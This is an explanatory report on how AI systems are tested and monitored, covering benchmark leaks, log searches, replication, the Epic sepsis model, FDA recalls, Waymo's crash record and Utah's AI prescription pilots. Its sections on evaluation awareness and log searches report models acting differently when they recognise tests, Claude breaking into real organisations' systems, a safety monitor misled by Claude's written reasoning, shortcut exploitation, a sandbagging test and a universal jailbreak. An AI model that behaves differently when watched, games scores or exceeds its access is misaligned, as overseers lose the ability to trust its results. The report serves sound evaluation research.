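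*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) says public benchmarks will almost inevitably end up in training data, and proposes publishing them in a form that models can answer but not learn from. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which examined 20 benchmarks, reports that the problem is getting worse. Some base models, which have not yet gone through the later stages of training, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

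If the 1,000 emergency cases used to test the chatbot had been online for a year, its 98% score might reflect memorization. Outsiders usually couldn't check this because of the gap in disclosure that Wan and colleagues found.

MLCommons makes it harder for developers to train on its official test prompts by not showing them the prompts or telling them which ones their system failed. But testing a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers means sending the prompts there, and MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data. It balanced its practice and official sets so that a system should score about equally on both, so a much better practice score suggests that the developer trained on the practice prompts. The comparison would not reveal a leak of both sets.

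### When the model can tell it is a test

Like people, AI models may behave differently when they know they are being watched. In early 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, noticed that some versions of Claude sometimes recognised when they were being tested, which it called evaluation awareness. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a later study by Apollo and the MATS research programme, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The leading models of the time could distinguish tests from real use almost as well as people could, though they tended to overestimate how likely a test was. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that autumn, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

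In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce published an experiment on a related ability, which it calls user awareness. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address, and gave it 280 user identities. Seventy were well-known people in AI, 70 were invented people with the same employers, 70 were celebrities from other fields and 70 were ordinary Americans. The tasks were the same for every identity and unrelated to the user. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that were close to harmful.

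On average, the differences were small. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI people than with ordinary Americans, and its confidence in solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower. It refused borderline requests from both groups about equally often. Some names had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the normal spread for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

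The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Askell's name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their written reasoning, which testers can read. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. For the latest GPT and Claude models the figure was below 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, as saying "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

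Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful, and most of the shifts were in what the models said about themselves. But such shifts still complicate testing, because a safety researcher who tests a model from a work account learns how it treats safety researchers. Even three million trials from that account would not make the sample representative of patients. Testers can measure the effect by running the same prompts under different identities, as Transluce did.

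Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise and counted how often its models took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. The models might be more careful in a setting they took to be real. But Anthropic warns that models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Unless testers know which effect is stronger, they cannot tell whether to adjust a score up or down.

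### Searching the logs

One advantage of logs is that a model cannot adapt its behaviour to an investigator who reads them later. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed the logs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It found them among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did.

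The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had reached only two of the affected organisations by then. Neither had noticed anything, and a count of complaints would have been zero.

Anthropic searched a whole set of runs rather than a sample, which avoided sampling error, but the set was incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had used an AI agent for the search, which missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which a more careful reading of the original 141,006 transcripts could not have uncovered.

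Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

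This is much better evidence than the first search, but its strength still depends on how many incidents the scan and Claude would miss. They found all four known incidents, which is weak evidence of a low miss rate. The formula for clean samples still allows a miss rate of up to 53%, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it set up the search. A stricter check would be to plant invented incidents in the logs and count how many the search finds. If it found 60 out of 60, the miss rate would probably be below 5%, at least for incidents like the invented ones.

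A model that reads logs can also be misled by the reasoning recorded in them. Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour, on the transcript of the most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

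Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. The logs were good evidence of what Claude did but much weaker evidence of why it did it. In July the company wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it concluded that Claude had been biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

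Some relevant records may not exist, like the classifier logs for the contractors' chats, and others may belong to somebody else. For instance, Anthropic's September assessment leaves out an incident that UK AISI reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Before relying on a count of incidents, a reader should ask for a list of all the places where the model ran, showing which ones the search covered.

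The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few developers could search on Anthropic's scale. Legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a test run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, so it no longer has to rely on finding traces of such access months later.

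## When must someone else repeat the test?

Developers usually choose their own test questions and search their own logs. Even a developer who does both honestly can publish a result that nobody else can reproduce.

### How an honest result goes wrong

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot builds 20 versions, each of which would handle 97% of emergencies correctly in the long run. It tests all 20 on the same 1,000 written cases and releases the version with the highest score. Luck typically moves each score by about half a percentage point, so the best score will probably be about 98%. On new cases, the released version would still get 97%, so it would miss 3% of emergencies rather than 2%, which is 50% more than the published figure implies. The developer has tuned the chatbot to the test set, though nobody has cheated. The same thing happens more gradually when engineers keep fixing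 the chatbot's errors on the test.

A result can also change because the patients are different. Suppose the chatbot advises calling an ambulance in 98% of real emergencies and in 10% of all other conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, only about 1% of the people it advises to call an ambulance need one. If one in 100 is an emergency, about 9% do, even though the chatbot's error rates are the same.

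Many medical models produce a risk score, and someone must choose the score that triggers an alert. A low threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. If the developer picks the threshold after seeing the results, it will suit the patients in that test but may work poorly for others. A developer who tests at five hospitals, or measures accuracy in five ways, can also publish only the best figure without saying anything false.

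### Same test, new data or new test

An outsider can run the same 1,000 cases through the same chatbot and score them the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association for frontier developers, calls this replication. According to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), replication can expose mistakes in the original scoring, or show that small changes in the prompts alter the result. It requires nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which a developer may be unable to share securely. Frontier models also vary in how they answer the same question. But if the chatbot answers consistently, a perfect replication will reproduce the lucky 98%, because the cases are the same.

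Testing on new data applies the same method to different cases. Medical researchers call this external validation when the patients come from a site the developer did not use. A hospital that ran the chatbot on its own emergency cases would probably get the same 97%, or a lower figure if its patients were harder to assess.

Designing a new test changes the method as well. The hospital might hire actors who reveal their symptoms over several messages, instead of typing in one textbook description. The new test can show that the original measured the wrong thing. But if the new result is worse, the hospital has to do more work to find out whether the cases, the method or the chatbot caused the difference.

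### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The US company Epic Systems included a sepsis prediction model in its electronic health records. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it at the University of Michigan's hospitals for their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

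The researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on the past records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 0.63.

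With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. In only 183 cases, the flagged patient had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts seldom gave doctors information they had not already acted on.

Much of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could be counted as predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies, and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

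Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. If Singh is right, repeating Epic's analysis on Epic's data would have confirmed its figure. The Michigan study changed both the patients and the measure, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from each.

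A result from one hospital system may also not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* (2026) cites external validations of the first Epic model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Another hospital could not safely assume that either Epic's figure or Michigan's would apply to it.

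### What happened to the model

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital system can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The test used scores the model produced in daily operation, after each system had adjusted it.

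| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four, and this time the outside results were close to or better than Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. However, the threshold does not transfer between sites. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

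The last column contains patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, so the researchers excluded them. At Michigan, a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases.

The AUC also depends on how it is measured. The AUCs in the table count each patient visit once. When Wong and colleagues instead assessed every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed during the stay, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Both figures are correct, so a vendor could accurately advertise either.

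### Devices without published validation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often authorises AI medical devices without any published test on patients' data. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of the devices. For another quarter, according to the documents, nobody had done one. Most of the studies used old records, and only 2% were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, so a hospital often could not tell whether a device worked equally well for women and men.

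Nearly all these devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) points out that this lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. If nobody validated the original device properly, later devices can still enter the market because they resemble it.

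Two studies have asked whether makers recall unvalidated devices more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

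Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, including 43 that makers had recalled. The raw figures point the same way:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The difference shrinks after adjustment. In Ren and colleagues' model, a typical device with no reported safety problems has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Where the information was missing, the adjusted recall rate was 1.39 times as high as with a study, but the data were compatible with ratios from 0.84 to 3.52.

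Part of the raw difference may reflect hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone software, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. But Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. They also controlled for reported malfunctions, and if poor validation causes malfunctions that lead to recalls, this hides some of its effect. Their statistical method also shrinks weak associations by design.

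Unvalidated devices therefore seem to have more recalls, but it is unclear whether the missing validation is the cause. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm, because somebody has to notice the fault first. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the reason may also be that more hospitals use their products and find the faults.

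### Who else tests frontier models?

Developers still do most testing of frontier models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

Britain's AI Security Institute has one of the largest government testing teams, which it has been building since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. One of its hacking tests shows how much a result can depend on the set-up. When the institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).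 An outsider who repeated the test with the smaller budget might agree with a developer's reassuring result only because neither had let the model work for long enough.

The institute also tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against hacking requests. Its experts found a new universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. This showed that the safeguards could fail, but if the jailbreak had not worked, the institute would have learned little about requests that OpenAI had not thought of.

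The American counterpart's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on models. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the government finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Secret tests can help a government and a developer, but a hospital choosing a model cannot use them as evidence.

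Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. That worry is legitimate, but a company that can block unfavourable results can introduce selective reporting into outside tests as well.

Companies can also test each other's models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic ran its tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Both companies looked for unwanted behaviour the models were inclined to show. Anthropic's tests used simulated, high-stakes situations, often with many turns of conversation. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argues for such exchanges because designing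 the situations involves too many choices for any one team to explore.

The results were mixed, though reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. The exchange gave each company's models a test that their developer had not designed. It did not measure how often the tested behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic described the science of such evaluations as "far from mature". OpenAI soon replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which the exchange had not covered.

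### Do companies act on the findings?

An outside test can improve safety only if somebody responds to it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies respond to such tests. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings.

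Of these, 211 were unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers then applied preset criteria for significant risk, which left 179 findings. For each one, they searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

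The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Companies may have fixed some of these flaws anyway, because a developer that made a fix quietly, or announced it without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. But outsiders can't distinguish a silent fix from no fix, so they should not assume that a problem in a published evaluation has gone away. Governments did little to make up for this. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case.

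The Belfer Center compares this with food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. Verifying a fix would mean repeating the test on the changed model, preferably with new cases so that the developer cannot tune the fix to the old ones.

### When everyone uses the same flawed measure

Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors at each recognise 80 of them. A model flags 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. If both hospitals count only the recognised cases, both will conclude that the model catches 75% of cases, when it actually catches 60%. Adding more hospitals that count the same way would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

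The 2026 study of Epic's second version has a limitation of this kind. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so untreated cases did not count. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert could then be counted as a correct prediction. The researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version. Having physicians read the records would be a better standard, though it would take far longer and still rely on what staff had written down.

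For frontier models, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that outsiders also review a test's design, without necessarily running the test. They might ask, for example, whether a test of biological-weapons skills only measures general knowledge of microbiology. Reading what the model did can also help. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When people reviewed the successful runs, they found the model had exploited shortcuts in some of them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A second evaluator who used the same automatic scoring without this review could easily have confirmed the 13-hour estimate.

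Some doubts remain even after such a review. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, but that 52% of its reasoning records in these runs showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none did in the comparison runs. Another laboratory could repeat the test and get the same correct answers without learning whether the model would also answer correctly when it didn't suspect a test.

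## What does field testing add?

Even a perfectly repeatable laboratory test can leave out the people who will use the system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults a medical problem to solve, most of them with help from a language model, and compared their results with those of the models alone.

### When people use the model

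Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know these answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

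When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

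Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

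Even more was lost between the model's suggestions and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

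The experiment still falls short of a field test because the participants were not ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The models were also from 2024, and newer ones would do better on the written scenarios. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that improvement would help real users or just widen the gap.

### How many miles would be enough?

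Field testing suits road traffic better than medical advice, because crashes are easier to notice than bad advice and people have counted them for decades. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The formula for a clean sample of test cases, with miles in place of cases, gives the distance *n* that the cars must drive without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate is no higher:

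(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model and similar ones for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection does not affect the 275 million miles, because the formula above does not use that distribution.

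Less severe harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that a car does no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not demonstrate a low fatality rate before the cars went on sale, so the evidence would have to come partly from other methods and partly from cars already in public use.

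### Waymo's crash record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Google's project later became Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. On September 24, Waymo published its newest comparison with human drivers, for Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The reductions were 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The comparison includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

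The announcement gives no confidence intervals. However, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives more of the counts for the previous update, which ran to the end of March. Readers can use these to work out roughly how many crashes Waymo had and how much chance could have affected each result.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
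|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| An airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance alone therefore can't explain Waymo's advantage, even for serious crashes. But these intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, and an error in the benchmark could affect the comparison more than chance does.

The benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on surface streets, not motorways, in the same areas. Waymo wrote in 2023 that such a comparison must allow for road type, traffic, weather and time of day. It must also allow for crashes that human drivers never report. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes.

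These choices make a large difference. The table implies about 390 injury crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers and about 70 for Waymo. The human estimate is about five times the national figure of 77 injuries, while Waymo's rate is only slightly below it. The national figure is not a fair benchmark, because it counts injuries rather than crashes and includes motorways and country roads, where drivers meet fewer junctions and pedestrians. But the 82% depends on the human estimate, so an outsider should check that estimate first.

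Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a sober, attentive one.

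The data are weakest on deaths. Waymo's announcement combines deaths with serious injuries, and at the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Medical AI has no field record comparable to Waymo's mileage. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Several US states now run sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI under supervision. Utah's programme temporarily relaxes some of the state's own rules for each company that takes part.

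One of these pilots began in October 2026 and will run for a year. An app from the company Nolla Health prescribes topical treatments, such as creams, to adults whose acne is not severe. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and the software chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages, in which physicians gradually do less:

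| Patients | What physicians do | Highest error rate still possible if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review each prescription afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After that | Review a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The company describes the last stage differently. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla says a physician will review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

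The software can make some errors and still advance. Nolla says that each move to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. If they disagreed with 25 of 500, it could be as high as about 7%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires higher agreement in another pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. Agreement there must be more than 98% on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

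The absence of harm in the first stage is weak evidence that the software is safe, because physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient. The number of prescriptions they reject is more informative, but it measures agreement with physicians rather than whether the acne clears up. Physicians may also be inclined to accept the software's choice if they see it before making their own.

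Patients first depend on the software alone in the second stage. In the third stage, reviewers could easily miss an uncommon fault. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 200 is wrong, and a physician reviews 100 of the 1,000. The sample would contain no wrong prescriptions in about 60% of months.

Nolla's chief medical adviser is part of the physician team that oversees the pilot, so the company is partly checking its own product. A similar pilot by Doctronic, which began in January with prescription renewals, has the same weakness. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has since started an independent review.

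The state does not vouch for Nolla's app either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the arrangement is not an endorsement or approval and bars the company from implying otherwise in its advertising.

### Monitoring after release

The users and the software keep changing after a trial ends, so somebody has to continue monitoring the results. Legion, for instance, must send the state a monthly report on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or adverse health outcomes.

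Even careful monitoring can be slow to detect a change. Suppose the medical chatbot misses an average of five emergencies a quarter, and an update doubles that to ten. The developer investigates whenever it counts ten or more in a quarter, which would happen by chance in about 3% of normal quarters. The developer would have only a 54% chance of noticing the problem in the first quarter after the update.

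That assumes the developer hears about every missed emergency. If it hears about only half, it could lower the trigger to six reports, which would keep false alarms about as rare as before. Its chance of noticing the change in the first quarter would then be 38%. The developer can read the conversations, but it would need follow-up calls or hospital records to learn what happened to the patients.

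An update can also make earlier evidence obsolete, because that evidence describes the old version. Waymo's taxis drive more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars have had about three. A new version as dangerous as a human driver would therefore probably show up in the crash data within a week or two. But showing a low fatality rate takes 275 million miles, which the fleet needs over a year to drive. If Waymo changes its software more often than that, no single version can drive enough miles.

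Developers can apply evidence from an old version to a new one if they have good reason to believe that the change does not affect the harm in question. This is easy to argue for a new menu colour but hard for a new language model. Otherwise, they can return to an earlier stage of testing. Waymo is doing this with a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which it first tested with a specialist on board. In July 2026 it planned to carry only employees at first in four new cities. In Utah, Nolla must get the state's written consent before changing the methods or safety protocols in its proposal.

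### Rare harms and deliberate attacks

A field test can easily miss a rare harm, and no realistic trial is large enough to detect the rarest failures. If one patient in 10,000 had a serious reaction to a prescription the software should not have written, the first 500 patients would have only about a 5% chance of including a case.

More data of the same kind does little to address the risk of deliberate attacks. The statistical bounds assume that future use will resemble past use, whereas an attacker looks for situations nobody has tried. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes. A fleet could drive for years without an attack, until somebody found a flaw shared by every car with the same software and exploited it in all of them on the same day. The crashes would not be independent, so the earlier miles would provide almost no evidence about the risk.

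Millions of ordinary conversations with a chatbot are also poor evidence of how much it could help a skilled attacker build a weapon. An attacker who succeeded would not report it, and the harm might come years later. Evidence about such risks has to come mainly from people who attack the system to test it, such as the hackers in Anthropic's bounty programme.

### Testing on the public

Field tests expose people to a risk before anyone knows how large it is. Bean and colleagues avoided most of this risk by using invented illnesses, and they recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after models succeed with invented ones. Their participants also gave informed consent, and a university ethics committee approved the study.

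Utah went further with Doctronic's pilot, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. In April 2026 the state's medical board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state had not consulted it, which "potentially places Utah citizens at risk".

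The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex cases to a physician and that patients can always ask for one. Both are safeguards, but the first works only if the AI recognises complex cases, which is one of the things the pilot is supposed to test. Nolla worked with the board before launching its own pilot. Acne is also a better place to start, since a mistake is less likely to do lasting damage.

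In November, Utah published draft legislation on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it. By that definition, only the first 100 patients in the acne pilot get a meaningful review.

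Unlike patients, who can decline to use an app, pedestrians cannot opt out of sharing a street with driverless cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out one argument for accepting this, which is that imperfect cars may improve faster on the road and so save more lives overall. RAND also warns that public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. Waymo's results give the argument some support, but the people who shared the road with its first driverless cars faced the risk before those results existed.

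Utah's agreement forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to limit liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output, so a patient injured during the test can still sue.

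## What does a certificate say about an AI system?

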